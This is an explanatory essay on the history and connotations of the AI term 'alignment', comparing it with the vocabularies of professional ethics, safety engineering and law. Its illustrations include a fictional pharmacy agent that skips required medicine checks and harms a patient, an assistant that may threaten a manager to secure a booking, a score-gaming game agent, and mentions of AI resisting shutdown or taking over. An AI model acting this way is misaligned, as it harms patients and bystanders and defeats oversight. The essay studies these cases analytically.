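# The word "alignment" in AI: its history, its connotations, and how it compares with the languages of professional ethics, safety engineering and liability

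## What the word means and what it is compared with

In artificial intelligence, *alignment* is the match between an AI system's behaviour or aims and a chosen target, such as its developer's intentions or human values. *Misalignment* is a departure from that target. The term *alignment* spread among AI researchers from the mid-2010s and now names a research field. Older vocabularies for harm caused by technology focus instead on people's duties (professional ethics), hazards and controls (safety engineering), and fault and defect (law). Critics say the term draws attention to the machine and away from the people who build, sell and install it. Defenders reply that it names a technical problem that the older vocabularies have no word for.

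### Alignment and misalignment

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review published by the British government's science department, defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with "human intentions, values, or norms". The definition leaves open whether the intentions that count are those of the developer, the user, a particular community or society as a whole. A system can match one of these while missing another. For example, a chatbot that helps a student cheat follows the student's intentions but may be doing something its developer forbade.

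*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that the many definitions in the literature are not all compatible. A common one covers an AI's goals, values and behaviour. But scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so most research deals with behaviour alone, and its working definition is "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

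Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that some writers use "misalignment" to mean a departure from a specified target, whether or not anyone gets hurt, while others call behaviour misaligned because it turned out badly. He rightly wants the two senses kept apart, since an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. Almost any harm can be described afterwards as something nobody intended, so using the word for every failure doesn't help explain any of them. Of the two senses, an investigator can test only for a departure from a target, and only if somebody set the target beforehand.

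### The neighbouring fields

*AI safety* is work to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI. Bengio and colleagues call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious use or malfunction. Alignment does not guarantee safety under that definition, because a system that faithfully assists a fraudster is aligned with its user but unsafe for everyone else. Some writers use "AI safety" only for work on preventing catastrophes, especially those that pose an *existential risk*, the risk that humanity will go extinct or that its prospects will be permanently ruined.

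*AI ethics* is research and advocacy on fairness, accountability, rights and power in AI. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also lists transparency, privacy and sustainability among the principles around which the field formed, and traces both AI ethics and AI safety back to technology ethics, the social study of technology and safety engineering. The two fields have since grown apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83 percent of co-authorship links joined two people from the same field. Their method inflates that figure somewhat, because they sorted authors by the keywords in their papers, and co-authors share the keywords of their joint papers. Both fields use the word "alignment", but in Roytburg and Miller's summary, safety researchers treat it as a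 problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice and ask whose values the target represents.

*Professional ethics* consists of the duties people owe clients and the public because of their occupation. A pharmacist must not hand over a medicine she knows is dangerous to the customer, even if her employer wants her to serve customers faster. The duty is hers personally, and because pharmacy is a licensed profession, she can lose her licence for neglecting it.

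In *safety engineering*, engineers examine the whole system, including staff and procedures, for hazards, meaning anything that could cause harm. They then reduce the risk, the combination of a harm's probability and severity, to a stated level. The *Singapore Consensus* takes its sequence of steps from this discipline: specify what the system should do, validate that this is desirable, design and build the system, and verify that it meets the specification. *Assurance* is evidence that a system has the property claimed for it. A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

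### How a technical term comes to suggest more than its definition

A word's *connotation* is what it suggests beyond what it refers to. For example, "thrifty" and "stingy" can describe the same customer. *Framing* is broader, and means presenting a matter so that some causes, culprits and remedies stand out. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave frames four functions: they define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgment and recommend a remedy. His example was American news coverage during the Cold War, which presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the offence and American support for the other side as the remedy.

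Entman takes from William Gamson the observation that a single term can convey a whole frame, and that once the term is widely accepted, a speaker who uses another risks losing credibility or not being understood. Gamson's example was "affirmative action." Anyone who now proposes a different name for the alignment problem runs the same risk.

A common word can mislead people without anyone intending it. Researchers give the word a narrow definition in their papers, and other people then use it without that definition. Drew McDermott complained of something similar in a 1976 essay on the bad habits of AI research, which the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's later revisited. He used the term "wishful mnemonics" for programmers' habit of naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. A routine labelled UNDERSTAND may understand nothing, and the label may mislead the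 programmer before anyone else.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue against the word "alignment" itself. They say it evokes moral harmony between machines and people, while engineers typically pursue it through narrow stand-ins, such as a model of which answers people prefer. They add that an earlier generation of programmers would have called unintended behaviour a bug. They call such usage strategic because its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward them. This is a milder charge than bad faith, since an individual speaker may sincerely hold to the narrow definition.

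### What a listener may already hear in the word

The word "alignment" suggests different things to listeners depending on where they have met it before. Its most literal sense is the arrangement of parts in a straight line. A mechanic aligns a car's wheels by setting them to the angles the manufacturer specifies. Applied to AI, this sense suggests an exact target, a measurable error and a routine repair. It also suggests that the AI system, like the wheel, is not to blame for being misaligned.

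In politics, states and parties align with a bloc, which the non-aligned countries of the Cold War declined to do. This sense of the word suggests loyalty, and so the possibility of defection.

In the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons, alignment came to mean a character's morality. The linguist Mark Liberman recounts in *Alignment* (2025), a post on the blog Language Log, that the game's 1974 rules offered lawful, neutral and chaotic characters, and that a revision a few years later added a scale from good to evil. Someone who knows the game may think a "misaligned" AI system is wicked, with a settled disposition behind everything it does. A reader of Liberman's follow-up post, *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, traced the usage to Chainmail, an earlier battle game in which a creature's alignment was the side it fought on. If that is right, the moral sense of the word grew out of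 the political one.

Managers use "alignment" to mean shared goals. Another of the blog's readers raised a worry with a manager, who replied, "I am totally aligned with you." Used this way, the word suggests consent and goodwill without committing the speaker to anything in particular.

Sociologists used the word more precisely. In 1976 Randall Stokes and John Hewitt wrote of "aligning actions", the apologies, explanations and disclaimers with which people repair an encounter after someone departs from what their culture expects. Liberman thinks AI researchers now have exactly this gap between conduct and norm in mind, though he found no sign that they borrowed the usage from sociology. But in Stokes and Hewitt's cases, the person who departed from the norm often does the aligning, by answering to others for what happened. A developer aligns a machine from outside, and the machine is not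 expected to answer to anyone.

In machine translation, researchers align a sentence with its translation by pairing each word with its counterpart. Used this way, "alignment" suggests only correspondence.

The word "alignment" was already spreading through research before the AI usage took hold. In Liberman's rough search counts, it appeared about a tenth as often as "results" in the early 1970s, and well over one and a half times as often as "results" by 2010–2014. So when someone calls a model misaligned, one listener may hear a report of a calibration error and another an accusation of disloyalty.

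### One accident in four vocabularies

A fictional case illustrates the comparison with the other vocabularies. A pharmacy installs an AI agent, a system that carries out complex tasks with little human oversight, to handle repeat prescriptions. The manager tells it to cut waiting times. The pharmacy's rules require a check against the patient's other medicines before each approval, but the agent approves a batch of repeats without checking. One patient takes a blood thinner and has just started an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. She collects her tablets, takes them as usual and ends up in hospital with a serious bleed.

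| Description | The accident in one sentence | Grammatical subject | Next question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The agent pursued shorter waiting times and skipped a check that the pharmacy intended it to make. | The agent | Why did the system depart from its target, and where else will it do so? |
| Breach of professional duty | The pharmacist in charge let medicines go out that nobody had checked. | The pharmacist | What would a conscientious pharmacist have done? |
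| Uncontrolled hazard | Unchecked approvals could reach patients because no barrier stood in their way. | Unchecked approvals | Which control was missing, and what would have caught the error? |
| Defect or negligence | The supplier sold an agent with a defective design, or the pharmacy failed to take reasonable care in using it. | The supplier or the pharmacy | Who must compensate the patient, and what must she prove? |

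All four sentences may be true of the same afternoon, but an investigator would examine different things depending on the sentence: the agent's training and instructions, the pharmacist's conduct, the dispensing process, or the contract and sales literature.

Changing the facts can also make some of these descriptions false while others stay true. If the patient had never started the antibiotic and had taken her tablets without ill effect, the agent would still have departed from its target, the pharmacist would still have neglected a duty and the hazard would still exist, but a court would have little to compensate. If the manager had told the agent to skip the check, the agent would be perfectly aligned with the manager's intentions, but the breach of duty and the hazard would remain and the case for negligence would look stronger. If the agent had run the check but the pharmacy's records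 had omitted the antibiotic, the patient would still have bled, although nothing was misaligned.

Negligence law judges conduct by what people could have known at the time. Großmann recommends judging alignment the same way, so that people don't redefine the target after a bad outcome.

The word "misalignment" makes the machine the easiest subject for a sentence, but writers can still choose another. In "The pharmacy put a misaligned agent in charge of prescriptions", for example, the subject is the pharmacy. The dispute is over how much it matters that the machine is the easiest subject.

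### Three claims that critics run together

Critics of the word "alignment" tend to mix three claims that each need separate evidence: that it is ambiguous, that it misplaces responsibility, and that it changes what people believe or do.

Ambiguity is the easiest defect to establish, because it is visible in the definitions. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that researchers often disagree about what they are trying to align, as well as about the target. In the plainest conception it describes, aligning a language model means getting it to carry out its tasks reliably, for instance by making up fewer facts. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes research on aligning systems with human values for rarely trying to define values. Ambiguity is a real problem in a technical term, but it can be fixed. "Safe" and "reasonable" are ambiguous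 too, and engineers and lawyers work with them by settling on a meaning for each occasion.

The charge of misplaced responsibility is that the word puts the fault in the machine when it lies with people. One reader of Language Log wrote that the talk of aligning systems pretends that the problem is not "the stupid and evil human deployers". In a more academic version of the charge, *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that language models have no goals or intentions, so researchers who assume that they do will look for solutions inside the machine and underinvest in the institutions that keep people accountable. Clearer definitions would not answer the charge, because even a perfectly precise word could misplace responsibility. Answering it requires an argument about who could have prevented the harm and who ought to have done so. The pharmacy case suggests that this argument will not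 entirely favor the critics, because even if the agent intends nothing, its tendency to skip checks is a fact about the machine, and somebody has to find and repair it.

Whether the word changes minds is an empirical question. LaCroix and colleagues assert that such terms influence funding priorities, regulatory agendas and public trust. Their evidence is close reading and examples, which can show what a word may suggest to an audience but not how the audience responds. Entman warned in 1993 that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences readers, who bring their own ideas to it.

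Experiments can measure such influence, and sometimes it is large. In the best-known example, retold by Entman, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a disease that would kill 600 people and asked which of two programmes to adopt. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. Only 22 percent chose it when the description said that 400 people would die. But Kahneman and Tversky reworded the entire outcome, and their subjects had no other information. Changing one noun in an accident report that also names the pharmacy, the supplier and the patient is a much smaller change, and their result doesn't measure its effect.

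## How the field came to use the word

People worried about machines with the wrong goals long before they used the word "alignment". In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in the journal *Science* about machines that act too fast for their operators to interfere. He wrote that anyone who starts such a machine had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". His wording implies that a person chose the purpose and may have chosen badly.

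Five years later the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could design machines better than itself. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a 2023 history of work on existential risk from AI, presents the passage as an early hint of the danger.

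The phrase "value alignment" was in use by 2002, when *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Shachter, 2002) borrowed a problem from economics. In that problem, a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent who has different interests and whom she cannot fully trust, so she offers incentives. Shapiro and Shachter asked what happens when the agent is a piece of technology that can perceive and do only a few things, and so may not share its user's understanding of the task at all. They identified conditions that the two must meet before the user can trust the agent, and proved that it is always possible to create them. The paper appeared at a symposium on "Safe Learning Agents" and had almost no influence; about twenty years later, one reader counted 18 citations.

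From 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about the problem under another name, "Friendly AI". He co-founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California. By "Friendly AI" he meant AI whose goals make it good for humanity, even if it isn't polite, but outsiders took "friendly" to mean pleasant. A commenter on Language Log recalls that the difference between the technical and ordinary meanings confused people.

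In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of "the control problem" instead. He too started from principals and agents, and separated two problems. In the first, an AI project's sponsors need its developers to act in the sponsors' interest. In the second, the control problem, the developers need the finished system to act in the developers' interest. Bostrom thought ordinary management could deal with the first, and focused on the second. When Rob Bensinger of MIRI later recommended the word "alignment" to a fellow researcher, he explained it as a name for Bostrom's second problem. From the beginning, therefore, the word did not cover the developers' conduct, which Bostrom had already set aside as a separate and easier problem.

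### Who proposed "alignment"

MIRI changed its vocabulary in the autumn of 2014, and the people involved disagree about where the new word came from. Bensinger recalls that Stuart Russell suggested it to the institute that year, before anyone was using it publicly. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-author of the leading AI textbook. In *AI alignment*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, Yudkowsky (2015) credited Russell only with the phrase "value alignment problem". A forum user who hosted Russell at an event and asked him about the name reported that he denied coining it.

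Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares have since written that their 2014 paper on corrigibility introduced the term "AI alignment problem". They say this in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

This last claim looks mistaken. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) asks how to build a system that lets its programmers correct it or switch it off, given that almost any goal provides a reason to resist. The text in the January 2015 workshop proceedings never uses the phrase "alignment problem", and it uses "aligned" only twice, both times as an ordinary adjective. It says that a system looking for loopholes in its rules against deceiving its programmers has interests that "aren't aligned with the programmers'", and it describes the desired system as one "in a deep sense aligned with its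 programmers' motivations".

The version of the paper released in October 2014 probably did not introduce a new name for the field, although the phrase could in principle have appeared there and been cut later. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), the announcement of 18 October, described corrigibility as a new problem area in "Friendly AI research". Bensinger has gone back through the drafts of the research agenda that MIRI was writing at the time. They still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October, and "aligned AI" had replaced it by 20 November. Looser wording, such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers", was already in use before the switch.

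Russell's public statements are consistent with Bensinger's account but don't prove it. The charity evaluator GiveWell published notes of a discussion with him about the problem as *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). He pointed out that nobody knew how to write down what a machine should value, and that teaching it through rewards didn't remove the difficulty, since somebody must still define when to give the reward. These points appear under the heading "Defining value", and the word "alignment" appears nowhere in the notes. However, the notes are a summary, and he may have used words that the note-taker did not.

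Russell was certainly using the word by November 2014. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) called for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" and named "the value alignment problem". The essay replied to an online discussion dated 14 November and came out later that month. MIRI's drafts changed in the same few weeks, so the essay may have appeared just before or just after the change. The order wouldn't show who took the word from whom, because Russell and MIRI were already in touch.

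The conflicting memories may be compatible. Russell could have passed on a phrase he had met elsewhere, perhaps in Shapiro and Shachter's paper, and so truthfully denied coining it. Or he could have suggested "value alignment" and thought he was being asked about "AI alignment". His denial is known only from one sentence reported by someone else. Another forum user remembers Yudkowsky asking on Facebook for a good name for the field. If so, several people may have made suggestions. Nobody has produced a message from 2014 that would settle the question.

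The word's adoption is much better documented than its invention. On 23 December 2014, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced a report by Soares and Fallenstein, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. They called a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. This gave an ordinary adjective a technical definition and attached it to a research programme.

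### The case against "control", "safety" and "value"

The reasons people gave for adopting the word were mostly about connotation. On the Arbital page, Yudkowsky compared an advanced AI system to a rocket, which somebody has to point in a particular direction once it is built. He thought "control problem" sounded adversarial, as if the rocket were already pointing the wrong way and its builders had to wrestle with it. He and Soares repeated the objection in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, saying that "AI control" suggests building a system that wants bad things and then forcing it to do good ones.

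Soares and colleagues illustrated the engineering argument for this preference with a toaster. If a toaster is going to burn the bread, its designers should change the design rather than add a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. Soares and colleagues likewise thought it unwise to build a system that would try to resist its creators and then block each means of resistance, since a system smarter than its creators might find one they had missed.

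Yudkowsky complained that "AI safety" sounds like an addition to the real work. He wrote that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" because staying up is part of what it means to build a bridge. Russell had made the same point in his essay, noting that people who work on nuclear fusion regard containment as part of their field. Both comparisons are fair as accounts of design, but Yudkowsky's leaves out the building codes, inspectors and licensing boards that also keep bridges up by constraining the firms that build them.

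The rocket image is also awkward because a crew can aim a rocket accurately at a city, so accurate aim doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Yudkowsky nevertheless defined the field by its results, as research on developing machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". That covers much more than aiming, and researchers were soon arguing over whether "alignment" meant aiming a system accurately or making its outcomes good.

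MIRI also had to decide whether to keep Russell's "value". Bensinger gives two reasons for dropping it. One is that MIRI did not want people to mistake one part of the problem, getting a machine to learn what people value, for the whole. MIRI's research made the same distinction. The table of contents of its December 2014 agenda lists value learning as a single short chapter near the end, after a much longer one on making an agent's reasoning reliable and another on designing agents that tolerate their makers' errors.

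Bensinger's second reason was that "value alignment" can suggest two parties with separate values who need to reach an understanding. In everyday speech, values are something people have, and he thought "goals" or "preferences" were more neutral words for what a machine has. Yudkowsky had also been using "values" to mean what humanity truly wants, as opposed to what people ask for.

Outside the institute, the word "value" drew a different objection. A 2017 post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, *the value alignment problems problem*, recounted conversations in which AI researchers, when pressed, said they meant the user's values. The post argued that a political scientist or an economist would call those preferences, and that a person can prefer something that has no value at all. Dropping "value" avoids this objection, but a newcomer can no longer tell from the phrase what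 the system is supposed to be aligned with.

In a discussion of Russell's essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader recommended the name "AI goal alignment problem" to MIRI as a matter of branding. The reader argued that a company whose stock-trading programs rewrite themselves would want to know that the new versions were still designed to make it money. Such a company might have little interest in an institute devoted to saving humanity from unfriendly machines, but it could well pay for research on keeping goals fixed, even if the research was the same. This turned out to be a fairly good forecast of commercial interest, although the interest came with a chatbot rather than a stock-trading program.

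### From one institute to the laboratories

The word "alignment" did not catch on immediately. In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter, later signed by thousands of people, whose stated aim was AI that is "robust and beneficial". The press picked up "aligned" that spring, when Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) introduced Russell as someone who wanted machines to remain "aligned with human values". In a 2017 talk he was still using the term, and explained value alignment through King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Russell is the person most often credited with the word, but he never settled on it. The subtitle of his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, is "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control", which goes back to "control", the word MIRI thought too adversarial.

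MIRI kept "alignment" and applied it to a wider range of systems. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, surveyed eight areas of research on systems that learn from data. They asked how designers can ensure that the behaviour of such systems is "aligned with the interests of the operators". The 2014 agenda had referred to human interests, but operators are a much smaller group than humanity, and their interests may conflict with everyone else's. MIRI also replaced "superintelligence" in the title of the 2014 agenda, which it now lists as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

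The next important person to adopt the word was Paul Christiano, a researcher who wrote a blog called AI Control. Bensinger suggested "alignment" to him by email. Christiano still preferred "control" in 2016, but he later renamed the blog and moved it to ai-alignment.com, an address registered in 2017. He used "alignment" more narrowly than Yudkowsky did, to mean getting an AI system to try to do what people want, and later called this "intent alignment" to prevent confusion.

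Institutions then began to use the word in their names. Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at Berkeley, started the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new research, in April 2018. The Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical work, opened that July. In April 2020 Wikipedia's editors renamed their section on "motivation control" to "alignment". Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* brought the phrase to general readers in October 2020. Students met it in the fourth edition of Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, published the same year, which presents the alignment problem in its introduction, in the authors' own voice. The third edition, from 2009, had attributed such worries to Yudkowsky and others.

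The large laboratories had taken up the word by then. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a paper on "agent alignment" in 2018. Christiano had joined OpenAI, where he led a team that worked on aligning language models. Jan Leike, the DeepMind paper's lead author, later moved to OpenAI to head its alignment team.

A LessWrong contributor who traced this history concluded that nearly every current use of "AI alignment" descends at least partly from MIRI's. The sequence of borrowings makes this plausible for the name of the field. It would be harder to show for every use of the adjective "aligned", since Shapiro and Shachter came up with "value alignment" independently of MIRI, and "aligned" is an obvious word for two things that match.

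### Alignment becomes product work

Christiano also helped develop the technique that changed what most AI researchers meant by the word. In 2017 he, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was closer to the behaviour they wanted. One program learned to predict the answers, and a second learned to move the robot in ways that the first predicted people would like. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach the robot a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. This encouraged researchers worried about Wiener's problem, because nobody had to write the purpose down.

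The technique became valuable when OpenAI applied it to language models. Krueger (2026), in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, describes the problem with GPT-3, the 2020 model from which ChatGPT descends. GPT-3 could translate, but it did not follow instructions, because OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of text from the internet. Somebody who wanted the French for "apple" did best to type a list of fruits with their translations, stop after "Apple", and let the model continue the pattern with "Pomme".

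In January 2022 OpenAI announced a remedy in "Aligning language models to follow instructions". About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's own attempts from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model would rank highly. People preferred the retrained model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, even when the retrained model was more than a hundred times smaller. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they had matched the model to their contractors' preferences and their own, and did not claim to have captured human values in general. OpenAI used much the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released that November.

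David Krueger, the AI researcher who wrote the 2026 post, had worked on existential risk for years before this change. Many of his colleagues had thought it silly to talk about an AI system's intentions. After GPT-3 they could see that a model might be able to do a task and still not do it when asked, and that fixing this was a different job from making the model more capable. He remembers problems they had dismissed as nonsense becoming central to the field "almost overnight". But many of these colleagues now used "alignment" to mean just getting a language model to do what people want. Krueger thinks this broader use makes the situation look better than it is, because a model can follow instructions very well without anyone knowing what it would do if it were much more powerful.

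Others pointed to the commercial interests behind the work. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, connected alignment research to the business of building products to sell. One participant in a forum discussion complained that people in industry used "alignment" to mean making a model more knowledgeable or more useful to customers, and sometimes presented this as a matter of "human values".

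The word was still more than a marketing label. The method that made chatbots useful also made them more likely to refuse dangerous requests, and Christiano and Leike had developed it with the older problem in mind. But "well aligned" could now describe either a polite assistant or a machine that humanity could trust with its future. OpenAI seems to have felt the need for a distinction. In July 2023 it set up a team to work on controlling systems much smarter than people, a subject it called "superalignment", and it disbanded the team less than a year later.

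By 2025 the word covered a wide range of concerns about AI. That July the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which had hosted both Shapiro and Shachter's symposium and the workshop on corrigibility, invited papers for a special track on AI alignment. The call, which Mark Liberman reproduced on Language Log, listed eight topics. One was superintelligence, Bostrom's second problem, and others included security against attackers, government regulation, the fair distribution of risks, and ways for affected communities to choose the values that AI systems follow.

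### "Safety" falls out of favour

"Safety" became respectable before "alignment" did, but later lost some of that respectability. Krueger (2026), in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, dates the adoption of "AI safety" to around 2015 and sees it as an attempt to make worries about human extinction respectable by grouping them with ordinary engineering problems, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, which illustrated accidents with cases such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase.

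In Krueger's view, the strategy partly worked, but it also led many people with no particular interest in extinction to call themselves safety researchers. Those who were interested in extinction started to say "AI existential safety" to set themselves apart. They also used "alignment", a term most people outside their circle had never heard at the time. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the name for technical work on existential risk, and that it was the more specific term.

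A few years later, the two words had swapped associations. "Alignment" now suggested the routine work of improving chatbots, while "safety" had again become shorthand for the fear that AI could destroy humanity. Krueger describes a recent conversation in which a researcher told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". He thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

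One conversation is weak evidence of a change across a profession, and Krueger doesn't count how often people use either word. But he has seen the change unusually closely, as a founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute. The institute's name is stronger evidence that "safety" had become a liability, at least in politics.

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American government turned its institute into the Center for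 AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said when he announced the change that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

Krueger's explanation is that the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry had tied "AI safety" to "wokeness", and used the association to dismiss concerns about unemployment, autonomous weapons and extinction as well as bias. He concedes that researchers had made this easier, because racial and gender bias were among the first things they tried to remove from language models in the name of alignment and safety. The British government's explicit exclusion of bias and free speech supports his account, as does Lutnick's mention of censorship. But the British renaming also came with a real shift in emphasis towards crime and national security, so it was more than an attempt to placate Washington.

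"Security" suggests an enemy, such as a hacker, a terrorist or a hostile state, so it draws attention to people who might misuse or steal a system. The word fits poorly when a model harms its users with no attacker involved, or when a company releases a model too early.

The word "alignment" remained in use through these changes. In July 2025, five months after dropping "safety" from its name, the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control and acting as intended.

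## The different things "aligned" can mean

The claim that a system is "aligned" is incomplete on its own, like the claim that a person is "taller". To make it checkable, a speaker has to say what the system is aligned with, whose target that is, how closely the system matches it, and what evidence supports the claim.

Philosophers have proposed similar lists. In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, Baum (2025) treats alignment as a matter of degree. It is relative to an aim, such as safety, legality or the user's intent, and to a standard for judging that aim. He also asks whether the judge is one person or a community. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) asks whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". He thinks it is a mistake to talk of "solving" alignment for a complex system, because the system can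 serve its developer's goals well and a bystander's badly.

The pharmacy agent shows how much depends on how the blanks are filled. Suppose it approves 20,000 repeat prescriptions a year, and for one batch of 40 it skipped the check against each patient's other medicines.

| Aligned with what? | Whose? | How closely? | On what evidence? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction to cut waiting times | The manager's | Shorter waits than last year | Queue times | Aligned |
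| The intention behind it, to cut waits within the rules | The manager's | In every approval | A log of approvals and checks | Misaligned |
| The rule about checking other medicines | The pharmacy's | In at least 99.5 percent of approvals | The same log | Aligned |
| An interest in not being harmed | The patients' | For every patient | Hospital admissions | Misaligned |

The rows can all be true at once, so a supplier could truthfully advertise the agent as aligned while the patient with the bleed truthfully calls it misaligned.

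The evidence matters most before an accident, when nobody has a record of the failure. Suppose the supplier tried the agent on 500 sample prescriptions and it ran the check every time. An agent that skips checks at random in 0.2 percent of cases, as this one did over the year, has a 37 percent chance of passing that test. If it skips them only when a queue builds up, a test without a queue will never reveal the problem.

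Baum adds that an agent can produce the right result in the wrong way. In his example, Peter asks his AI assistant to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant. The assistant gets the booking, but it may have threatened the shift manager to do so. If it did and Peter doesn't mind, the assistant is aligned with Peter in both result and method, but badly misaligned with everyone else's standards.

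### What a system can be aligned with

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives a widely cited list of targets for alignment. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, mainly considers the simple case of one person and one machine. He starts with *instructions*, which a machine may follow too literally. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

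A machine that follows *intentions* does what the person means. To do this, it must know many things the person hasn't said, such as that a pharmacy manager who wants shorter queues still wants prescriptions checked. But people can intend foolish or harmful things. A fast machine will also meet situations that nobody has formed an intention about.

Designers could instead use *revealed preferences*, the ones people show by their choices. Gabriel points out that many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, and that everyday choices are weak evidence of what people would want in an emergency. People also choose things that harm them, and have preferences about how others should live. Deprived people may also have learned to want little, as the economist Amartya Sen observed. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that developers still rely heavily on preferences,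 for instance by giving users what their clicks suggest they want.

*Informed preferences*, what a person would want if she were rational and knew the facts, remove some of these errors. They don't remove malice, since someone who knows the facts can still want to poison another person. *Interests*, what is objectively good for a person, do better here, and people largely agree on the main ones, such as health, shelter and education. But it may be in someone's interest to steal. Somebody must also weigh one person's interests against another's and decide whether animals and people not yet born count.

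Gabriel's last candidate is *values*, where the machine does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". In practice it would follow somebody's beliefs about morality, and people disagree about those. Gabriel therefore thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to discover the true morality and program it in.

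Researchers often reduce this list to *intent alignment*, meaning that a system behaves as somebody intends, and *value alignment*, meaning that it acts in accordance with somebody's values. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger notes that a translation app only needs to translate when asked, while an agent that acts on its own initiative must also judge what its user would want next. Krueger adds that a user who has handed control to such an agent may not get it back if the agent judges badly.

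Neither kind of alignment guarantees the other. Baum imagines that humanity discovers the correct moral theory and builds it into every AI system. The Jones family sends one of these systems to do the weekly shopping, but it goes off to build wells and weave mosquito nets instead, because the theory requires it to help those in greatest need. The system is perfectly aligned with the right values but doesn't do what the Joneses asked.

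### Six problems with one name

People also use "the alignment problem" for quite different jobs. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, by Tushita Jha, Rory Svarc and Mateusz Bagiński, grew out of an informal 2024 essay by Jha and Peli Grietzer. They wrote the essay for the AI Objectives Institute, an organisation that tries to direct AI towards human autonomy and flourishing. Grietzer and Jha listed six problems, each of which somebody calls the alignment problem:

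- preventing a takeover by AI agents that have come to pursue goals of their own;
- making the way AI systems process information intelligible to people;
- making AI systems good at the tasks that users or designers set them;
- ensuring that AI strengthens people's control over their own lives and doesn't erode it;
- getting advanced agents to learn a human "utility function", a scoring of outcomes by how much people want them;
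- ensuring that AI has good long-term effects on society as a whole.

Anyone who treats one of these meanings as central is relying on a theory, usually unstated, about how it relates to the others. For example, many mainstream researchers count it as progress on alignment when a model does its tasks more reliably. Researchers who worry about AI takeover may dismiss the same work as ordinary product development with a safety label. The two groups disagree about whether reliability today makes a takeover less likely later, but they can argue about "alignment" for a long time without mentioning that question.

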